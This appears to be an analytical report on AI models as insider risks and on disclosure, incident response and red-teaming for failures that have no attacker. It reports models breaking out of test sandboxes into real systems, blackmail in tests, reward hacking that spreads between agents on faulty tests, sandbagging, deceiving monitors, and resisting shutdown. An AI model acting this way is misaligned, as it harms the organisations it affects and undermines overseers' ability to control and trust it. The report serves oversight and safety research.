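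The figure for identical copies assumes that a model's failures depend only on the action it reviews, but models also pick their words partly at random. If a model misses one in 100 harmful actions by chance, a second copy that reviews the action afresh is as good as an independent reviewer, but if the model always misses the same 1% of harmful actions, the second copy misses them too. If half of the failures were of each kind, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.5.

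The result can be worse still if another copy of the same model proposed the action. Whatever flaw led it to propose something harmful may also lead the reviewers to approve it, so they may miss far more than 1% of that model's mistakes. One commenter on Shlegeris's post compared this to hiring an accountant and an electrician, who would struggle to agree on a way to cheat you unless they shared a brain and only pretended to be two people.

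An agency can lower the correlation by using a different model, or a person, as the second reviewer. Chu notes that mixing model families makes it harder for an attack to spread between agents, since a prompt that works on one family may fail on another. The correlation probably won't fall to zero, because developers train their models on much of the same web text. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, especially if the second trusts the first and barely checks the work.

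A red team can measure the correlation by giving both reviewers the same invented harmful actions separately. Suppose the first reviewer approves 100 out of 10,000. The second will approve about one of those 100 if the reviewers are independent, and about 50 if the correlation is 0.5.

### The insider that no test can catch

Chu's April 2026 survey uses the term *agentic insider threat* for a model that becomes misaligned in training, without any outside attacker. Chu compares such a model to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals. The model passes its safety tests and works properly under observation, but goes wrong in new situations or at a larger scale.

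According to Chu, no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. This is true only because the definition of such a threat includes passing those tests. The conclusion doesn't depend on any of the 116 papers in the survey, and it doesn't tell us how common these threats are.

Developers need to know how many misaligned models would pass their tests, and only experiments can help them find out. The three saboteurs in Anthropic's sabotage game, for example, don't count as agentic insider threats under Chu's definition, because a test caught them.

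The definition also covers only a model's behavior in tests, although auditors can examine its training data and internal activity too. Elsewhere in the survey, Chu divides the threat into two types. A model with a *dormant* flaw behaves normally until something triggers it, and Chu recommends looking for such flaws inside the model, which a developer can do before release. In *alignment drift*, an agent with long-term memory gradually changes as it gains experience. Chu cites simulations that suggest significant drift after about 1,000 interactions, though this is a rough estimate. Tests before release are of limited use against drift because the fault doesn't exist yet.

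Chu wants developers to rely less on testing before release and more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring makes sense for drift, which appears as a gradual change in behaviour. But by the survey's own account, monitoring can't detect a dormant flaw before its trigger occurs, and may not recognise it even then. Dormant flaws are a reason to do more testing before release, especially of a model's internals.

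### Guarding the off-switch

The main objection to treating a model as an adversary is that developers shouldn't build one they need to treat that way. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that, by design, an advanced AI and its operators "should never come into conflict". If the AI has an off-switch, its developers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to stop the AI from destroying it.

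The argument's premise is that an AI searches for ways to reach its goals. If developers run a search for ways onto the internet and rely on barriers to block it, their safety depends on the search finding nothing. A search more capable than the developers may cover routes they never imagined. Even if it finds no way through, they have wasted computing power on a program that works against them. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it.

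This is compatible with the security mindset that Yudkowsky recommended on the same website. Developers who attack their own design before running it are less likely to have to fight the AI afterwards.

The principle also allows for fallback defences. Arbital still recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet, much as engineers build a containment shell around a nuclear reactor without expecting the core to melt. If the AI did try to escape, its developers should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed. Blue teams could likewise treat an alarm that stops a model from doing harm as a sign that something went wrong earlier and needs investigating.

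Nobody knows how to build an AI that fully satisfies the principle. An AI with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid that. If its developers give it the goal of having an off-switch, it may still have a reason to keep people from pressing it. If they give it the goal of being switched off whenever people wish, it may try to influence what people wish. Arbital calls this a major open problem. The reasoning applies most clearly to systems that pursue a goal relentlessly, as AIXI does, and less clearly to current language models.

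Developers therefore need the fallback defences in the meantime. Shah and colleagues likewise put better training first and safeguards second. A government agency, by contrast, buys a finished model and usually can't change the model's goals, so fallback defences are most of what it can provide itself. Apollo's advice therefore suits the agency better than the developer.

### Do stories about hostile AI make models hostile?

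Another objection is that treating AI as an adversary might help make it one. Models learn from text that includes many descriptions of machines turning on people. In March 2025, the alignment researcher Alex Turner suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict such text would be more likely to adopt bad goals. Several groups tested related ideas in 2026, with mixed results.

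Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch and varied only what they read about AI. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. On questions whose situations also appeared in the added documents, the results were:

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
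| Ordinary web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The extra hostile documents had only a small effect, and none on a separate set of questions they didn't cover. The well-behaved examples helped on both sets. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about evil robots, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing the evil robots alone. Oddly, after the second stage of training, the model trained on the hostile documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained only on ordinary web text.

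OpenAI then trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on documents from the same collection. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents shifted answers in the expected direction on questions like those Tice and colleagues used, but by less than in the earlier study. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, OpenAI found no consistent difference between models trained on documents about good AI and those trained on documents about bad AI. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AI did better.

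Anthropic has the strongest evidence that stories about AIs affect how models behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when it had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had read about AIs, probably in science fiction. In one test, a Claude model misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through later training.

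This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the blackmail. The result may differ from OpenAI's because of the documents or the training that followed. Anthropic's documents explained Claude's values at length, and its later training targeted harmful behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out.

Later training can easily override what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of principles or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. When the two methods conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured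 profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, much as Jose and Stastny's model kept its reassuring beliefs about cheating.

But a few stories can have a large effect if they come late in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, models picked up more traits from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive characters. Stories about a kind adviser who turns nasty may therefore be more dangerous to train on than stories about a murderous spaceship computer.

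AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* defends writing about dangerous AI. The group writes such scenarios itself, so it has an interest in the answer. It argues that the second stage of training influences a model's values more than the first, and that one more story adds very little to what has already been written. Baines and colleagues' results support the first point. If hostile text turns out to matter, a developer could leave it out of the training data or add better examples, which would be easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about the risk. An agency has little reason to avoid discussing insider risk from models, though it might avoid training a model on the discussion.

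### Careless insiders and flatterers

Insider-risk programmes have always had to deal with honest mistakes, even though the word "adversary" doesn't fit them. *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, a 2026 post from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, ranks careless insiders as a bigger risk than malicious ones and notes that AI systems can do great damage without any motive. Restricting a coding tool's ability to delete databases works equally well whether the tool is malicious or mistaken.

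But looking for a motive can do harm. In the UK sandbagging game, the blue team mistook an innocent model's weakness for deliberate underperformance. A team that starts by assuming it faces an adversary may make this mistake more often.

Sycophancy fits poorly into the category of insider risk, even though it can meet both parts of the definition. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to check an assessment, and the model agrees with a mistake because the analyst sounds confident. The agency might act on the mistake and damage national security. Yet the model has used only the access it needed, no secret has leaked, and the log shows a routine request. The memorandum addresses leaks, accidental spills, sabotage and theft, but not flattery. A second model trained on similar ratings may flatter the analyst too.

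Intelligence agencies already use units that argue the opposite side, such as Israel's *Ipcha Mistabra*, to counter people's tendency to agree too readily. To check a model for the same tendency, an agency can adapt Apollo's first recommendation and test whether the analyst's apparent opinion changes the model's verdict.

Sabotage and flattery can also look alike. *Story Imprinting* repeated its experiment with Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, and found that it sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even before it was trained on any of the stories. The researchers read some of these conversations, and the model seemed to have taken the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and given in. A safeguard that blocks dangerous advice doesn't need to distinguish this from sabotage, but the developer does, because the two need different fixes. A model that gives in needs training to stand by good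 advice, while for a model that has learned sabotage from stories, the first step is to find those stories in its training data.

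## Do disclosure and incident response work without an attacker?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is proud of her plan to open a café, and it calls the plan excellent. A friend pastes in the same plan without comment, and the chatbot gives three reasons the café will lose money. They report the difference to the developer.

Security teams have a routine for such reports. They receive the report, reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, find out who is responsible, get it fixed and tell the people affected. This works well for an unpatched server, but every step is difficult with the café report because the fault is a statistical tendency that many models share.

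### Which reports do companies accept?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and that only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. They then counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. Some of the results were:

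| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

The types they counted don't include flattery or deception, though either might qualify as harmful output. The companies' reasons for excluding a flaw included that it was expected behaviour, had no demonstrable impact, posed little risk, couldn't be reproduced consistently or couldn't be patched. A company could reject the café report for any of these reasons. Yet Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI companies and found that most of the incidents concerned what models had said, while the policies mostly dealt with technical flaws.

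Some programmes have since widened. In March 2026, OpenAI began offering rewards for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents (models that operate software by themselves) if the reporter can point to plausible and material harm. No attacker is necessary, so an agent that wiped a user's files unprompted could qualify. Flattery is on none of the programme's lists, but OpenAI may still reward a report about it if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the reporter can suggest "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A café owner would find it hard to suggest such steps, because the remedy is probably retraining.

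In 2026, people can be paid for reporting some harmful acts by an AI agent, but they are unlikely to be rewarded for showing that a model has a bad tendency. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post that compares three developers, describes Anthropic's current safety bounty as a search for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information. Google pays for reports of "rogue actions" by its AI products when they have a clear security impact, but not for reports of made-up facts. The post recommends that all developers also pay for evidence of harmful scheming, such as a model blackmailing its user. Developers accept some misalignment reports without paying for them. When Anthropic announced a jailbreak bounty in 2024, it also invited reports of any concern about model safety.

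A finder also has to work out where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. The team consulted 49 experts and built a form that can send one report to many developers, government agencies and incident databases at once.

The form follows a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, and accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm yet. An early question is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. If the answer is no, the form leaves out the questions about attackers. This small change to a security form means the café owner doesn't have to make up an attacker. Longpre and colleagues don't yet have evidence that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

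### Two hundred reports in Las Vegas

At the DEF CON conference in August 2024, 495 participants examined OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). The organisers counted behaviour as a flaw if it clearly departed from the *model card*, the document that states what a model is for and how it should behave. Hackers usually prove a flaw by demonstrating it once, but because a model's answers vary, these participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs (CSET, 2024).

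Most participants, used to the older standard, sent in single prompts that had got past OLMo's safeguards, and the judges returned most submissions at the first stage of review. After complaints, the judges added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 prize for systematic failures. So many jailbreaks came in that the judges had stopped paying the $50 by the end of the first day. Both rules annoyed one security engineer, but he kept going and eventually won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have persisted without the small prizes. The software logged every prompt and answer, which kept participants from showing only the failures.

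This standard suits tendencies well. The café owner could submit her plan 50 times with the remark about being proud and 50 times without it. If the chatbot praised the plan 40 times with the remark and 15 times without it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. She would then have to try other plans to check that the effect wasn't specific to hers.

Few users will rerun a conversation enough times to measure how often a fault occurs, and rare faults take many more tries. A developer can automate these tests, so it makes more sense for the user to supply the conversation and the developer to measure the rate. Requiring systematic evidence with each report is reasonable in a contest for hackers, but in a public reporting channel it would shut out the people most likely to notice flattery by the model.

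A fixed threshold for reproducibility causes similar trouble. OpenAI's programme requires hijacks of an agent to work at least 50% of the time, which the forum post calls far too strict. OpenAI's announcement applies that figure only to hijacks, and the post quotes a more flexible rule for partial or probabilistic results that requires the researcher to show that a high-impact result was not a fluke. The flexible rule is better for misbehavior, because the coding model that deletes a database in one of every 50 requests to free up disk space would fall far short of a 50% threshold.

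The DEF CON rules also required a report to show that the model's behavior violated a written commitment. If a developer never says that its model should give frank advice, nobody can show that flattery departs from the model card. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so the café owner could cite it. This requirement gives developers a reason to keep their documents vague, because the less they promise, the harder it is to show a violation.

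### Who has to fix it?

Unlike a leaked password, one flattering answer about a café usually isn't serious on its own, so whoever rates the report has to consider how often the model flatters people, how many people rely on it, and what they do as a result. Google already rates reports of abuse by impact and probability, according to Piao and colleagues. Developers could do the same for flattery, estimating probability from how often it occurs in ordinary conversations.

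Finding the responsible person is difficult because a chatbot usually includes more than a model. At DEF CON, many reports about OLMo were actually about how it was connected to WildGuard, a separate filter. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, which made jailbreaks easier. In the café case, the praise might come from the model's training, or from a company that built an app on the model and told it to be encouraging. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, but most forms collect only the model's name.

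Other developers' models probably flatter café owners too. When many programs share a faulty piece of code, its maintainers can write one patch for everybody, but each developer has trained flattery into its own model, often using similar ratings, and has to train it out separately. Developers can still learn what to test for from a shared report, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

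Coordinated disclosure also involves a period of secrecy, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before developers fix it. Secrecy makes little sense for flattery, which can harm users without an attacker. Users who know about it could protect themselves at once, for instance by asking about a plan as if it were someone else's. Developers should normally publish such findings straight away. They may have reason to delay if the details would help someone manipulate vulnerable users, or if they want to keep some test examples out of the next model's training.

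The fix may be only a change to the documentation. One DEF CON participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the model card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this makes harm to responsible users much less likely. But the change can help only people who read the card, and the model went on giving the same advice. A warning about flattery would help even less, because people flattered by a model tend to think its opinion is objective.

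### An intrusion by the developer's own model

Incident response starts after harm has happened. In 2026 Anthropic had to respond to four incidents, none involving an outside attacker, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

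Much of the security routine worked. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth while gathering records for METR, which evaluates AI models and is now investigating independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automated filter selected. It found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic also notified everyone affected, which was possible because the victims were identifiable organisations.

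Explaining the incidents was harder. In July Anthropic described them mainly as operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. Investigators would not take a human intruder's account of an attack at face value, and developers should treat a model's account the same way. A model's account can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old records, the ones that read the model's reasoning missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

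In ordinary incident response, *eradication* means removing whatever the intruder left behind, such as malicious software or stolen accounts. Anthropic had nothing like that to remove, and it found no single cause when it searched its training data. In a simulated version of one test, the model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a reduction of about 60%, but a security team would not close a case with the threat only partly removed.

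*AIR* (2026), a proposal for incident response in AI agents, has the agent check after each step whether it has caused an incident. If it has, the agent stops the harm, restores a safe state, and writes a rule that checks its future plans for the same kind of mistake. *AIR* calls this last step eradication, which is a modest use of the word because the rule leaves the model's tendency unchanged. Such a rule may be enough to prevent database deletions, since it can name the dangerous action. It would be hard to write one for flattery, which consists of ordinary sentences.

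### Notices, recalls and 42 attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 AI companies about flattering and misleading chatbots. They asked for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Such letters have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but they put companies on notice before a possible lawsuit.

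The Attorneys General (2025) call a model sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The rest of their definition repeats, almost word for word, OpenAI's description of its faulty GPT-4o update. They define a "delusional output" as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including one in which a chatbot presents itself as human, so read literally the term covers any arithmetic mistake.

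Several of the letter's 16 demands resemble incident response. The demands would have companies log incidents publicly, publish a timeline for responding (24 hours for high-risk outputs, for example), name the executives responsible, and let outsiders test models before release without retaliation. These demands need no attacker and carry over easily. The letter also calls for tests to "ensure" that models produce no potentially harmful flattery. That demand doesn't carry over easily, because no test can guarantee that a tendency is absent. A company could meet a maximum rate of such flattery, and a regulator could check it.

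The attorneys general also want companies to recall a model if they can't stop its dangerous outputs, and they cite a checklist for recalling consumer products. A hosted chatbot is easier to recall than a physical product because users don't have to return anything. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update this way, but it needed an earlier version that behaved better. Developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

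Another demand is to notify users directly if a model exposed them to potentially harmful flattery or falsehoods. A similar list from Georgetown Law (2025), published a month earlier, calls for notices that follow a "Flo" model. This seems to refer to Flo, a period-tracking app that had to tell its users that it had disclosed their health data. A company can usually look up whose data it shared, but to find the users its model flattered, it has to have another model grade their conversations.

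Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and 1% contain harmful flattery. A grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags 900,000 conversations correctly and 1.98 million wrongly. If the service notified users about every flagged conversation, more than two thirds of the notices would be false alarms, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Notices make more sense for rare and serious cases that a reviewer can check first, such as a model encouraging a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. That user can still act on the warning, and might never have suspected the advice otherwise.

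### What California counts as an incident

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, gives four kinds of incident:

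- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its adjustable numbers), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

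Only the theft of weights clearly involves an intruder. The deception clause is the most unusual from a security point of view, since it treats the model's own conduct as the incident and doesn't require that anyone has been hurt. It sensibly excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests. A developer may still find it hard to classify deception that occurs during a test of something else.

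The law's thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that flatters users into harming themselves one at a time would not meet that definition, and it is hard to call it out of control when it is doing what training reinforced. Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside the law as well. They involved break-ins at real organisations, but Anthropic reports no injuries and says Claude never tried to hide its actions.

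The duty to report also applies only when training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that reaches the same abilities with less computing power is only encouraged to report. The attorneys general are concerned with the small, frequent harms that SB 53 leaves out, but their letter is not legally binding. The European Union is also starting to require incident reports under Article 73 of its AI Act.

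### What can isolating an agent achieve?

Defenders disconnect a computer infected with malicious software from the network so that the infection can't spread. AI agents that work in teams can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

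Agents running the main model, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of each other's code. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The groups weren't assigned at random, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that one agent's cheating caused another's. The smaller experiments are better evidence of causation because they changed only what the record contained. The spread also depended on the task, since no agent cheated in networks working on a second problem.

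Isolating an agent that cheats should help to some extent, since other agents can't copy a cheat they can't see. But removing the agent leaves its code in the record, where others will still find it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Announcing that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The obvious next step is to delete the cheat from the record, which Vaid leaves to future research.

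Restarting the agent seems to work rather well. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Restarting therefore removed most of the influence, which came from the conversation itself.

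A fresh copy of an agent still has the original's tendency to cheat. A clean computer stays clean until malicious software infects it from outside, but these agents could start cheating without seeing another agent cheat. Isolating every known cheater would therefore not have stopped them. When lone agents were told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

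Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When an unmarked record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. To contain cheating, a blue team should therefore let agents post warnings before the system accepts any work.

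Changing the model can also help. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a developer would have to test the models it plans to use. Somebody should still correct the faulty test, because an honest agent can't pass it and a restarted one will have the same incentive to cheat.

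## What should a team for failures without an attacker look like?

No one is obviously responsible for a model's tendency to agree with people's mistakes, whereas whoever wrote a faulty test can correct it. Security staff look for intruders, misuse teams look for malicious users, and the people who train the model may have caused the tendency. A developer has to decide who should look for it, how they should look, and how much power they should have to delay a release.

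### Who tests what

OpenAI divides its work on severe risks mainly by subject. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to both accounts, which Constantin (2026) gives in *OpenAI preparedness team*, biological risks and cybersecurity now have separate leaders.

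OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe harms, also separates safeguards against malicious users, such as resistance to jailbreaks, from safeguards against a misaligned model, such as evidence that it follows instructions and rarely deceives. A developer needs both because, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out, safeguards against misuse aren't meant to withstand a model that deliberately subverts them.

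Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company plans an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It also plans regular assessments of how Claude tends to behave, with a red team to test the auditing methods.

The UK AI Security Institute has put attackers and alignment testers in one Red Team. Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, describes three sub-teams, for alignment, misuse and control, which share methods and tools. People also move between them. The acting head of the alignment sub-team, which studies models' propensities, previously worked on misuse, according to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*.

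Flattery fits awkwardly into all of these arrangements. The AI Security Institute says its alignment research is about how reliably AI systems behave as intended, which would cover flattery, but the alignment sub-team concentrates on loss of control. A separate group called Human Influence produced the institute's 2026 sycophancy study, according to the institute's publication list.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms that meet five criteria, including being "instantaneous or irremediable", and leaves persuasion to other policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, includes "harmful manipulation". But it defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour, as in election interference, and a chatbot that agrees with a lonely user has no strategy. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic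 risks. It is reasonable to keep these policies narrow, but as a result the companies' most formal procedures for stopping a release don't apply to flattery.

### Who can delay a release

At both companies, testers advise the executives, who make the decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, makes recommendations to the leadership. A committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

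| Organisation | Who assesses the risk | Who decides on release | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A board committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who write a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve in some cases |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own testers | The developer | The institute shares its findings with governments |

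Companies do sometimes delay training or releases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed parts of the Astra model's development and release to strengthen protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this was the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber concerns.

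OpenAI also introduced a useful rule for stopping work. A highest-priority monitoring alarm alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so people who want to continue have to show that it is safe. Thirty minutes would be far too short to investigate flattery, but a developer could hold an update for a few days until someone had measured any odd behavior its testers had noticed.

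Anthropic has moved towards more discretion. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Testers have less influence under such a policy, because they have to persuade the executives each time. The argument about competitors is also much weaker when the problem is flattery, since delaying one update for a week to measure it hardly changes who leads the industry.

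### What outsiders add

Developers also bring in outside testers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) say in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that these testers find new risks, look for ways around safeguards, supply expert knowledge and give an independent view. In one of their examples, which involved no attack, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built automated tests that detect when the model departs from its assigned voice.

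The paper also admits six limits:

- Findings go out of date as the model changes.
- The work costs a lot of time and money.
- Testers may suffer from reading disturbing material.
- A newly discovered attack can help criminals if it leaks.
- Testers who get early access may gain an unfair advantage in research or business.
- As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

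Leaks matter less for flattery because it needs no secret technique, but outdated findings matter more because one update can change how a model treats everyone. Testers should therefore have the version that users will get, including its memory and standing instructions. Ahmad and colleagues note that only the released product fully shows which protections are in place, but by then the public is already using it.

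A developer's own staff generally decide first what outsiders should test, though the outsiders can broaden the list. If nobody inside the company thinks to test for flattery, the outsiders may not either. Ahmad and colleagues suggest planning each test around the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The words "or what" leave room for a failure with no attacker, but they don't help anyone find it.

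### Starting from the harm

Hazard analysis looks for such failures more systematically. A threat model starts with possible attackers, while a hazard analysis starts with harms and works backwards to the conditions that could cause them. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one of the most influential methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They recognised that accidents can happen among parts that are each working "as designed", as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) puts it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) divides the method into four steps, which an invented case can illustrate.

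Suppose a man believes he has found a formula that predicts lottery numbers. It fits the last 50 draws because he adjusted it until it did. He is thinking of betting his savings and asks a chatbot to check the formula.

First, the analysts list the *losses* they want to prevent and the *hazards*, the system states that could lead to those losses. Here the man could lose his savings, and his family could suffer too. The hazard is that the chatbot supports a false belief while the user is deciding whether to act on it.

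Next, they draw a *control structure*, which shows who influences what and what information each of them gets back:

| Who acts | What they influence | What they learn from |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Which updates users get | Test scores and usage figures |
| The training staff | Which answers earn a reward | Users' ratings |
| The company behind the app | The chatbot's standing instructions | Reviews and subscriptions |
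| The chatbot | What the man reads, and what goes into its memory | The man's messages |
| The man | What happens to his savings | The chatbot's answers |

The developer learns about this case only through the man, who is delighted with the answers. His wife may know about the savings, but she has no contact with anyone who could correct the chatbot.

The analysts then look for *unsafe control actions*. STPA has them consider four ways in which each action could cause the hazard:

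| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to act | The chatbot doesn't suggest trying the formula on draws that the man didn't use to build it |
| Someone takes a harmful action | The chatbot calls the formula a real discovery |
| Someone acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The chatbot mentions the flaw only after helping him plan his bets |
| Someone stops too soon or goes on too long | The chatbot disagrees once, then gives in when he insists |

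They do the same for everyone else in the control structure. For example, managers might approve an update before anyone has measured how it handles false beliefs.

Finally, they work out *causal scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. The training staff may have rewarded answers that users liked. The company behind the app may have told the chatbot to be encouraging. The chatbot may have saved "the user has a formula that predicts the lottery" to its memory and treated it as fact in the next conversation.

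The memory can turn an occasional mistake into a lasting one. Suppose the chatbot wrongly supports the formula in 10% of conversations. Without a memory, the man would average about two bad answers in 20 conversations. If the first mistake is saved to the memory and makes the chatbot support the formula in every later conversation, he would average about 12, and the chance of a bad answer in the twentieth conversation would be 88%. A team that tested only the model would measure a 10% failure rate, and a team that tested only the memory would find that it accurately saved what the chatbot had said.

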